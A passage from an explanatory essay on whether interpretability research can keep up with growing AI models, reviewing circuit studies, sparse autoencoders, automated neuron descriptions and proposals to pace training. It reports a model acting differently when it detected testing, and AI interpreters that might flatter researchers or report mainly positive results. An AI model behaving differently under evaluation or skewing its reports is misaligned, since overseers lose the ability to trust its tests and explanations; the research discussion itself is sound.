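Hendrycks and Hiscott also reject step 3. They think developers can set safety objectives and engineer a model to meet them without knowing its mechanisms. Barez and colleagues take a middle position. They think mechanistic analysis is most needed to find intentions that a model's outputs don't reveal, to show that a capability is absent, and to give guarantees that cover untested inputs. They suggest that partial understanding and good safeguards on behaviour may be enough for much ordinary use. They call waiting for full transparency the "complete understanding" trap, because it would delay useful applications and the experience gained from them.

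One example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being tested, which made its safety test results hard to interpret. Researchers found a direction in its activations connected with this awareness and used steering to suppress it, so they could observe how the model behaved when it was less aware of being tested. They were able to do this without working out how the model recognises a test.

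In the invented example, this kind of reply lowers the share of the model's computations that researchers need to understand from 100% to perhaps a fraction of 1%, which they may already have passed. But it works only for problems that somebody has thought to look for. If a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, Barez and colleagues want it to report exactly what it searched, not that the model has no such circuit. A cautious developer who read that report would still have to decide whether to release the model.

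Amodei also wrote that the race was not all-or-nothing and that every advance improves people's chances of diagnosing a problem. That makes his argument more plausible but less alarming. If each advance helps a little, less research leaves the risk higher, but there is no date on which interpretability is suddenly too late.

### Letting AI do the interpreting

If AI speeds up research in general, it might speed up interpretability too. AI systems already write descriptions of features and test them, with mixed results. Whether this helps researchers understand models in time depends on how much AI also speeds up capability research.

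Suppose AI lets two years of progress in the invented example happen in one, for both interpretability and capability. Explained parts then grow sixteenfold a year and the models ninefold. Full coverage takes 8 years instead of 16, but a dangerous model also arrives in two years instead of four, with coverage at the same 3.2%. Faster research improves the outcome only if interpretability speeds up more than capability does.

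There are reasons to doubt that it will. METR found the acceleration on tasks with clear answers, and few questions in interpretability have clear answers. A program can check whether a description of a feature predicts when the feature is active, but it is much harder to check whether an account of a model's motives is complete. Barez and colleagues add that an AI system can repeat the same error across every feature it analyses, report mainly positive results, or shape its explanations to suit what researchers seem to want. If developers then use those explanations to improve the next generation of AI interpreters, the errors may reinforce themselves.

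One proposal is to have human experts check a random sample of the explanations, for instance 5%. For a model with ten million features, that is 500,000 explanations, which would take one person about 21 years of full-time work at five minutes each. A team could do this once, but repeating it for every new model would be difficult. Sampling is also much better at catching widespread errors than at catching a single wrong description that hides a fault.

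### Slowing capability down

If interpretability can't speed up enough, developers could slow down instead. In the invented example, suppose developers stop building larger models for one year, starting in year 4, while research continues at its usual pace. Coverage rises from 3.2% to 12.6% over that year, whereas it would have reached only 4.2% if the models had kept growing. If developers paused from the start, researchers would reach full coverage in 3.3 years, the same as if they had tripled the growth of their output.

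Amodei hoped to gain time in a similar way. He argued that controls on exports of advanced chips to China could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability more reliable before building the most powerful systems. He expected competition to make any slowdown practically impossible if the United States and China were level. He was nearly as doubtful about slowing down companies within democracies, given the economic value of AI, and compared it to stopping a freight train with a toe. But he thought compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

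In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed making the slowdown conditional on understanding. Under the plan, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree on a limit based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross it until their ability "to understand and monitor AI behavior" had reached a concrete milestone. This would change the last step of the argument, because the dangerous model could arrive before the understanding only if somebody broke the agreement. Pachocki also expected current methods of auditing models to work less well as capability grows, which would mean that understanding could decline unless researchers improved those methods.

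His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Mechanistic interpretability might provide such a successor, but so might another method, and developers could meet the condition without explaining much of the model.

Most criticism has concerned the limit rather than the milestone. Davidmanheim explains that loss per token is hard to compare between companies because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models each have a total loss of 120 on the same passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens averages 1.2 per token and the one that splits it into 150 averages 0.8. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on loss would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development,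 partly because developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but noted that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. A limit would give developers a reason to get more out of that stage, which has its own alignment problems. They could also spend the pause finding better ways to train models, then advance quickly once the limit was lifted. The pause would therefore delay a dangerous model by less time than the pause itself lasted, so researchers would need to use the time well and know beforehand which test of understanding they were trying to pass.

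## Experiments that trace one behaviour through a model

Researchers can test whether interpretability keeps up with larger models by explaining a behaviour in a small model and then attempting something similar in bigger ones. They choose a behaviour, look for the parts of the model responsible, and change those parts to see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Between 2022 and 2025 they went from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to a commercial Claude model. They could still find important parts in the larger models but had more trouble working out what those parts did.

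### Picking the right name in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". They generated 100,000 sentences of this kind from 15 templates, and the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

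A person could do this task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and saying the one left. GPT-2 small does roughly the same with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which Wang and colleagues sorted into seven classes.

1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* get the same information by a longer route. They attend to the token after the first "John", where *previous-token heads* have recorded that "John" came just before. These three classes have nine heads between them.
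2. At the end of the sentence, four *S-inhibition heads* (S for "subject") attend to the second "John" and copy the information about it to the final position.
3. Three *name-mover heads* also operate at the final position. The S-inhibition heads have changed their queries so that they attend less to "John". They attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score.
4. Two *negative name-mover heads* do the opposite and lower the score of "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging makes the model's mistakes less costly in training.
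5. Eight *backup name-mover heads* take over the copying if the regular name-mover heads stop working.

Wang and colleagues found the heads in roughly the reverse order, starting at the output, using a form of activation patching called path patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later part of the model, whereas path patching changes it only for the parts a researcher chooses. This separates heads that affect the answer directly from heads that affect it through other heads. The replacement values came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so they contained no information about which name appeared twice.

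The researchers then designed further experiments for each class of head. For example, to check that the name-mover heads copy names, they calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The backup heads surprised Wang and colleagues, who had expected the model to fail when they disabled all three name-mover heads. Instead, the score gap fell by only 5%. From that result alone, a researcher would have concluded that the name-mover heads were unimportant.

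#### How much the circuit explains

When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, the remaining heads preserved 87% of the score gap. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so a high score on this test doesn't show that the list of heads is complete.

They therefore ran a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, this should affect both equally. It did when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the worst combinations, removing some of them made the two score gaps differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original gap of 3.56. The full model evidently had other ways of doing the task. The statistical tests of published circuits that won a workshop prize in 2024 address the same weakness.

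The explanation also covers only attention. The MLP blocks ran normally throughout, and nobody worked out what they contributed. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task.

The work took five researchers and a long series of custom-made experiments, and they still did not have time for some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads. A quick look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, suggested more complicated behaviour, since some of the heads that affected its output did not attend to either name.

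### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

A year later Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it produces the letter A, B, C or D in answer to multiple-choice questions.

This behaviour appears only in large models. On a standard set of questions, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about as well as guessing. The smaller model scored 32% when the researchers used the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it could identify some correct answers but not match them to their letters. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla does this matching, not how it identifies the correct answer.

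The researchers found the parts fairly easily. Every head and MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so they could calculate how much each one directly raised the score of the right letter without a separate run for each. Just 45 components, 32 of the model's 5,120 heads and 13 MLP blocks, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. The researchers then put the values of all 45 from one question into a run on another question with a different right answer, and the model mostly switched to the first question's letter.

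Working out what the parts were doing was harder. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. The researchers could reduce these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads any worse at the task. In one head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. This explains why three dimensions were enough, since four equidistant points fit into three dimensions but not two.

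The researchers guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, so that B means "second item". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. With random letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads contributed almost nothing, although Chinchilla also did badly on those questions. The heads seem to represent partly an item's place in a list and partly something specific to the letters A to D.

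Lieberum and colleagues wrote out the heads' procedure as a few lines of code, but admitted that the variable names were only approximately right. Nobody could use the code to predict what the heads would do with a list labelled 1, 2, C, D. They didn't report how many hours the work took, but they called it "very labor intensive" and wanted future researchers to automate as much of it as possible.

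### The same behaviours in models of different sizes

Chinchilla was larger than GPT-2 small and was studied on a different task, so either difference could have made it harder to explain. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) kept the tasks the same and varied the model. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, whose developers had saved copies throughout training. The tasks were picking the right name, choosing a year later than a given one, matching pronouns to names and matching verbs to subjects.

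A program did most of the searching. It estimated the importance of every connection between components and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on the task. The number of runs needed doesn't grow with the size of the model, so this is much more practical than testing each connection in turn. The researchers still skipped the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models because they required too much computing power. They also had to work out by hand what the components did, and they studied the procedure in detail only for the name task.

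The heads that performed the task could change during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept doing the task as well as before. But the general procedure, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one, stayed the same for the rest of training and was similar in models up to 2.8 billion parameters.

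The details varied between models. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although the larger models did. One type of head lowers the right name's score in GPT-2 small but the wrong name's score in Pythia. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

These results partly support the universality claim from *Zoom In*. Someone who has explained the name task in one Pythia model knows what to look for in the next, but must find the heads again and will probably have more of them to examine. Tigges and colleagues warned that harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways, might not show the same consistency. The Pythia models also all share a design and training data, which could explain some of the similarity.

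### Circuit tracing

An attention head or MLP block can serve many unrelated functions, so a diagram made of these parts is always somewhat vague. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a method that builds the diagram from features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

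#### The replacement model

Researchers begin by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which only reconstructs activations, a transcoder predicts a block's output from its input, so its features approximate the block's computation. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. If the model strengthens the same signal over several layers, the transcoder can represent this as one feature instead of a chain of near-copies. This makes the diagrams easier to read, but it may hide steps the model takes.

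Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives the **replacement model**. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time, on text where the original was right but not very confident. Small errors at each layer add up, making the replacement too inaccurate to study by itself.

The researchers therefore correct it separately for every prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each block's true output and the transcoder's imitation, and add that difference back as an "error node". They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two compute it in the same way.

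#### The attribution graph

An **attribution graph** is a diagram of how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the output. With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature *s* and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight from it to feature *t*. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph.

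Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program removes the least influential features, which typically makes the graph about ten times smaller while losing about 20% of what it explains. A person then labels the remaining features and groups those with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tested was good enough.

#### Dallas, Texas, Austin

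Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to activate "say Austin". The graph also contained a direct route from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

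A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it against Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model answer with something other than a capital. They then traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should have made no difference.

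#### A quarter of prompts, a few hours each

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful cases, and even these captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

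Each graph explains a single token. At three hours per token, tracing a 2,000-token chain of reasoning would take one person about three years of full-time work. Many tokens are trivial and wouldn't need to be traced, but someone would have to decide which ones matter. Anthropic said that handling reasoning of this length would require a better method and perhaps help from AI.

### What the graphs leave out

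The most serious gap in the 2025 method was attention. The graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, their graph showed only that it answered "B" because of features connected with the token "B", not how it had identified B as the right answer. Two years earlier, Lieberum and colleagues had learned more about this kind of step in Chinchilla by studying attention heads directly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that their method was in some ways a step backwards on induction heads too. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of features and adds this information to the graphs.

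Error nodes are another gap, because nobody can interpret them. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in which the spelling was scrambled, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. They could see features connected with refusal but could not trace where these came from. This failure is worrying because people who want to misuse a model often write unusual prompts.

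The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model's answer may depend on a feature that something else has switched off. The labels can also be wrong, even for features used in simple addition, which researchers can check against every pair of two-digit numbers. When they looked only at examples of text, they sometimes mislabelled these features. They took one to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

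#### A check against a known mechanism

The company Goodfire tested circuit tracing on a behaviour that other researchers had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small favours endings later than 11. Earlier work had found individual neurons that, for any starting year, raise the scores of later years and lower the scores of earlier ones.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features and traced this one prompt. Several of the most influential features were clearly relevant, becoming active just before larger numbers in ordinary text. But they did not behave like the known neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6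 to 14.

So the graph identified the right subject but showed a somewhat different mechanism from the earlier account. The transcoder may have divided one general comparison into many narrow pieces, or it may have learned its own way to produce the same outputs. Choosing features from a single prompt probably also favoured those specific to years near 11. If nobody had studied the behaviour before, researchers would have had no earlier account to compare with the graph.

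### Automation, and what people still study

Anthropic's release *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it easier for others to use the method on several publicly available models. Reading the graphs takes most of the human time, and some researchers have since tried to automate it. One attempt, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, covered only short factual prompts on a model with 2 billion parameters. The approach would need adapting for long chains of reasoning and larger models, which the paper lists among its limitations.

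Researchers also need a way to tell whether an AI system that explains circuits has discovered anything. The natural test is a circuit that has already been explained, but the best-known explanations are in the systems' training data, so a system can pass by reciting one without examining the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 described the GPT-2 name circuit, including its classes of heads and some of their locations, and cited published work on it. GPT-5 credited the circuit to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

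Researchers still use GPT-2 small for this work. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) returned to the name task because answers are easy to score and there is a large literature to compare results with. These are good reasons to choose a test case, but they also mean that some of the effort goes into a model from 2019.

### What one traced behaviour can show

The studies report how much they explained, but their percentages measure different things.

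| Study | Model | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 87% | Score gap preserved when only the circuit's heads work normally |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 80% | Share of the positive direct effect on the right letter that comes from 45 components |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, up to 2.8 billion parameters | At least 80% | Task performance preserved, a threshold the researchers set in advance |
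| Ameisen and colleagues | An 18-layer test model | 50% | Test cases in which the replacement model chose the same next token |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% | Prompts tried that gave satisfying insight |

The figures fall as the models become more advanced, but this isn't evidence of a trend, because each figure is a share of something different and none is a share of everything the model does. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's behaviours, so researchers don't know how many are left to explain.

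The interventions provide good evidence about cause and effect on the inputs that researchers tested, but extending the conclusions to slightly different inputs is riskier. Wang and colleagues used their circuit, an explanation built on 15 templates, to design passages that might cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes by mentioning both names twice. One passage added a sentence about Mary's good day between the trip to the store and John's gift of a bottle of milk. On such passages the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The prediction succeeded, though they conceded that someone could have found such passages without the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads were now attending to the second "Mary" as well, which their explanation did not cover.

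The choice of behaviours also matters. Wang and colleagues picked a task that a simple procedure can solve, and Lieberum and colleagues used the six subjects on which Chinchilla did particularly well. Lindsey and colleagues called their cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and described them as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some situations.

Even a single example can show that a model is capable of something. Anthropic's researchers found strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, although it produces one token at a time and they had expected to find that it wrote rhyming couplets without planning ahead. In one couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line that ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a line ending in "habit". But they found such features in only about half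 of the poems they examined. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model had not planned or their transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

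## Experiments that try to read every part of a model

Researchers who trace a single behaviour, such as planning a rhyme, can only use parts of the model that somebody has already identified. Others have tried to identify all the parts first. They split a layer or a whole model into pieces and ask how many a person can read. From 2023 most of them used sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer with a learned dictionary of features instead of its neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had co-written *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that turning away from neurons had been a mistake and that most of them are readable without such a dictionary.

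### Three dictionaries

In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic studied a small transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on the neurons' activations and focused on one with 4,096 features. One researcher rated samples of features and neurons on a scale of 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the researcher could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron did.

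The dictionary was readable, but it lost information. When the researchers replaced the real activations with its reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that its neurons normally provide. With a much larger dictionary and a weaker penalty, the model kept 94.5%. In the smaller dictionary, 168 features were dead, meaning they never became active in a large sample of text.

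Seven months later the company tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, using the residual stream halfway through the model. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. But dead features made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the next and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. Amodei's later figure of more than 30 million features for this model must include the dead ones. If even a small model holds a billion concepts, as he guessed, researchers had found closer to 1% of them than 3%.

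The researchers also looked for specific concepts the dictionary had missed. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Rarity seemed to explain the gaps. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when it appeared about once in every *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of working features. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features to have an even chance. Anthropic said that finding a full set of features with the method it used then would take far more computation than training the model had.

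In June 2024 OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Its researchers kept only the *k* strongest features for each token and added a term to the training loss that trained dead features, those that had stopped activating, to reconstruct what the others missed. Only 7% of the features ended up dead, so a large dictionary can keep most of its features in use.

OpenAI's reconstruction scores much better on some measures than on others. A common measure is the percentage of the damage from deleting a layer's activations that the reconstruction avoids. By this measure the dictionary recovered 98.2%. But GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. These figures can both be right because deleting the activations does so much damage. If the normal loss is 2 and deletion raises it to 12, recovering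 98.2% still leaves the loss at 2.18, and developers spend large sums to reduce loss by that much.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thought that many people outside the field did not realise how much inserting an autoencoder worsens a language model's performance. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best available autoencoders usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. That was for a single layer, and tracing circuits requires autoencoders at several. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's study, basically agreed, and suggested also judging autoencoders by whether people can explain when each feature becomes active. Nanda agreed too, but pointed out that it is hard to convert a loss accurately into an amount of computation.

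| Model | Dictionary | Dead features | Quality of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, 2023 | 4,096 features | 4% | Keeps 79% of the neurons' benefit |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | 34 million | 65% | Accounts for at least 65% of the variation |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 16 million | 7% | Like training with a tenth of the computation |

The measures in the last column differ, so the table can't show whether dictionaries capture less of larger models. OpenAI tested this by training dictionaries on a series of models of different sizes. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. This is the most direct support among the early results for the claim that understanding falls behind with scale. But it concerns only reconstruction accuracy, and an accurate dictionary isn't necessarily readable.

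### Features that split, absorb each other or fail to reappear

A larger dictionary also splits features found in a smaller one. In the one-layer model, the smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three: one active mainly on the letters, one mainly on the digits and one on strings that encode ordinary text. A feature for San Francisco in the smallest Claude dictionary corresponded to two features in the next and eleven in the largest.

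Researchers call this feature splitting. A finer description can be useful, but feature splitting means that a model has no fixed number of features. A claim to have found 10% of them therefore has no definite meaning unless someone chooses how fine the description should be.

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied it in 2024 using a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They found features that seemed to mean "starts with S" and were active on most such words, but not on a few ordinary ones, such as "short". A more specific feature for "short" represented its first letter instead.

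The training penalty favours this because one merged feature adds less to it than two separate ones. The merger loses nothing, since every occurrence of "short" starts with S. The general feature's label still seems convincing, but the feature now has exceptions that the label does not mention. Such exceptions could be serious for a feature labelled "deception", because it might miss the most specific sorts of deception.

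The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. Training starts from random numbers, which a program generates from a "seed". In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, and changed only the seed. Only about 30% of the features were the same in both. The other 70% need not be wrong, because there may be many reasonable ways to divide the same activations into features. But an auditor who finds no dangerous feature in one dictionary has to consider that another seed might have produced one. Barez and colleagues also list duplicate features among the method's failures.

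Even a perfect dictionary of features would leave a great deal to read. Anthropic's June 2026 research notes report that a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them "boring" ones about syntax or particular words. In one experiment, researchers averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the autoencoder. This gives one short list of features per turn instead of one per token. They tried it on an exchange in which the assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, whereas the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. But they were worse for picking out a given turn from ten, at 74% against 95% for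 the ordinary features, because averaging loses the specific words.

### Having one model describe another's neurons

No team can read millions of features or neurons by hand. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI, in a project that Cammarata had started, showed how to hand most of the job to a language model:

1. Collect passages that strongly activate a neuron, and mark how active it is on each token.
2. Give them to GPT-4 and ask for a short description, such as "words about movies".
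3. In a separate run, give GPT-4 the description and some new passages without the activations, and ask it to predict how active the neuron will be on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is roughly their correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.

Because each description is scored on how well it predicts the neuron's activity, a vague or mistaken one should score badly. The researchers applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and most descriptions did score badly. In a test where half of the passages strongly activated the neuron, about 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining roughly half of the variation. That share fell to about 0.2% on passages chosen at random. The method also worked less well on larger models.

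A low score can mean that a neuron is unreadable, that the description is poor or that GPT-4 is bad at predicting activations. Paid human labellers wrote somewhat better descriptions than GPT-4, but theirs also scored poorly, so at first the neurons themselves seemed to be unreadable. Later results suggest that the method was a larger cause of the low scores. In 2024 Transluce trained smaller models to write and score descriptions and used them on every neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It judged these descriptions to be about as good as those written by human experts.

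These descriptions still cover only the inputs that activate a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama activates on questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron raises the score of "John". Transluce's automatic description of the neuron does not mention the name.

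By November 2026, Goodfire was using AI agents that run their own experiments on a neuron before describing it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the results in three ways on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Curt Tigges had also led the study of circuits in the Pythia models.

- An AI judge that read a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
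- When the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair. This applies to strong activations.
- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Writing such text is the most impressive of these, because it requires a description that holds beyond the examples it was based on. The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones. In a million passages, it would pick out 950 correctly and 49,950 wrongly, so only about 2% of its picks would be right. It is much easier to tell a neuron's topic from random text than to predict when the neuron will be active in ordinary use.

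### Human tests of vision models

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether better vision models were also easier for people to understand. They showed participants some images that strongly activated a unit and some that barely did, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a participant who does much better has understood something about the unit, even if they can't put it into words. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models.

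None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the 2014 network that Olah's team studied, and some appeared to be harder. Neither larger models nor larger training sets helped. This evidence is better than the evidence behind most claims about readable neurons, because the participants had no stake in the outcome and the researchers did not select units that looked interesting. However, the experiment measured only whether people could recognise which images activate a unit. A person can do that without knowing what the network uses the unit for, and a unit that looks incoherent in photographs might make sense to someone who can see its connections.

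The result also does not show that understanding gets worse with size. If scale makes no difference, the units from 2014 and the newer ones should be hard to read for the same reason. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1 to find that reason.

### The cat-and-car neuron, reconsidered

Two observations in *Zoom In* contributed much to the superposition hypothesis: a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah in 2019, now thinks they misinterpreted both observations.

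According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata explains the first neuron as a detector of a V shape common to cats and cars. In the circuit, the car feature does reach the dog neurons. But if the network were storing it there to save space, some later neuron should read the combination back out as "car", and Cammarata found none. He never saw a second circuit of this kind and knows of no published one.

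The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons. He then retrained the network with architectural improvements that have since become ordinary, keeping the size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions that differed 300-fold in size were also broadly readable. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. The hypothesis predicts instead that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated features together.

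This is good evidence against one explanation of one network's messy layers. It doesn't show what happens in language models, where features are rarer and Olah expected superposition to be worse. Cammarata also decides what counts as easy to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues' test would be a natural way to check that judgment, since their participants have already provided a score for the original network.

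#### Two poles per neuron

For language models, Cammarata counted neuron poles. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but neurons in most current models work differently. Each computes two numbers from the residual stream, *g* and *u*, and its activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g) \times u .$$

SiLU is a smooth variant of the rectifier that is close to zero when *g* is very negative and close to *g* when *g* is large. Since *u* can have either sign, so can *a*. The neuron adds *a* times a fixed direction to the stream, so a negative *a* pushes the stream the opposite way. One neuron can therefore respond to one kind of text with positive activations and to another with negative ones, and each sign is called a pole.

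In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, another of Alibaba's models, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. The researchers do not yet understand 2–4% of the poles. They found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. If these figures hold, a model's size does not explain why its neurons are hard to read.

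Cammarata explains most of the offshoots by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron extends what it detects to neighbouring cases, and then to the neighbours of those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Superposition also allows a neuron to detect several things, but in an arbitrary combination, whereas on Cammarata's account each leads to the next.

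People are good at finding links between unrelated things, so a plausible story about how two jobs are related proves little by itself. A fairer test would ask judges to rate how closely related two jobs are without telling them whether the jobs came from the same neuron. Shone and Dunlap instead counted how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at the same moment, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That is strong support for readable outputs, although the John neuron would pass this test while responding to two unrelated subjects.

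### Pruning the weak activations

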